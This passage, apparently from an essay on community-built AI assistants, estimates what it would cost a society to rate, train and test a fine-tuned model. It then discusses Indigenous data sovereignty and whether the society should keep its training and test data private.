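Testing is the limit when a group cannot tell which of two versions is better. If raters accept 70% of one version's answers and 73% of another's, the group should add test questions and raters before it adds training examples.

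### A budget for the society

Guo and colleagues' smallest training set, the Arabic one, had 644 questions. Rating nine answers to each question would mean 5,796 ratings, which would take about 97 hours at one minute per rating. That would cost about $1,500 at $15.50 an hour, or $1,740 at the $18 they paid. The budget below uses $18 an hour for all members' time, even though many would volunteer.

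| Work | Hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty randomly chosen members meet for 12 hours each to agree on principles | 600 | $10,800 | Assumed |
| Another 400 members spend half an hour voting on the draft | 200 | $3,600 | Assumed |
| Members write 644 questions | 32 | $580 | Number from Guo and colleagues; three minutes each assumed |
| Members write 80 example answers | 80 | $1,440 | Number from Solaiman and Dennison; one hour each assumed |
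| Members rate nine answers to each question | 97 | $1,740 | Numbers from Guo and colleagues; one minute each assumed |
| Members write and judge the tests | 83 | $1,485 | Assumed, apart from the 150 questions |
| A technician prepares the data and runs the training, at $75 an hour | 40 | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Ten rounds of instruction training and DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model | | $80 | Together AI's minimum charges |
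| **Total** | **1,132** | **$22,725** | |

The testing row covers 150 ordinary questions and 300 prompts about danger. For the ordinary questions, three members judge answers from both the trained model and the original model with the principles in its prompt. For the prompts about danger, two members read each answer. The budget leaves out the cost of running the assistant, which could exceed the budget's total in the first year if the society rents a processor around the clock.

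The ratings make up less than 8% of the total cost. All the training data, including the questions and example answers, makes up about a sixth, while reaching agreement makes up nearly two-thirds. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions about meetings. If the society already has written rules that 12 board members can confirm in a three-hour evening meeting, the total falls to about $9,000, and the training data becomes the largest expense at 42%. The assumption of one minute per rating matters less, since doubling the time would add only $1,740.

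When a better base model comes out, the society can reuse its principles, questions and example answers. It would have to judge the new model's test answers, which takes about 60 hours. It might also rate the new model's own answers to a quarter of the questions. Repeating the work would cost about $3,100, including 20 hours of a technician's time and another $80 for computing.

The first round costs about $1.14 per member of the society. An association of 500 people doing the same work would pay about $45 per member, because a small group needs almost as many questions, ratings and tests as a large one. If members of either group volunteer their time, the group pays about $3,080 in cash, nearly all of it for the technician.

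### Keeping the data private

If a group publishes its data, developers can include it in the next base model. In its August summary of the Culture Funnel research, Cohere (2026) calls data from communities themselves the ideal way to fill the gaps, but acknowledges that collecting it at scale is expensive and difficult.

Some communities refuse to publish their data. First Nations in Canada have long asserted rights of ownership, control, access and possession (the OCAP principles) over information about their people. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles (unrelated to the CARE dataset) call for collective benefit and for Indigenous authority over how others use the data.

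These demands come from a long history of outsiders recording Indigenous languages, stories and medical information and then controlling or profiting from them. Individual consent doesn't solve the problem, because a song or a ceremony may belong to a family or a whole people, and custom may allow only certain members to hear it. Publication is also very hard to reverse, because once several companies have trained models on a text, the community has no practical way to get it back.

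Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows that a community can build language technology without giving up control of its data. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech in the Māori language from volunteers in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It also developed a licence that lets others use such data only in ways that benefit Māori.

If a community refuses to publish its data, new base models will contain no more information about the community than the old ones did, so it has to supply the same information each time it changes models. Outside researchers also cannot find errors in the data or include the community in their tests. A community that will not upload its data to a training company has to train on machines it controls, which usually means using a smaller model or paying much more.

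The society could publish its lending principles and overall test results but keep the test questions private, so that they don't end up in another developer's training data. It should also be careful about publishing a trained model, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which here could include what a member told the volunteers about her husband.
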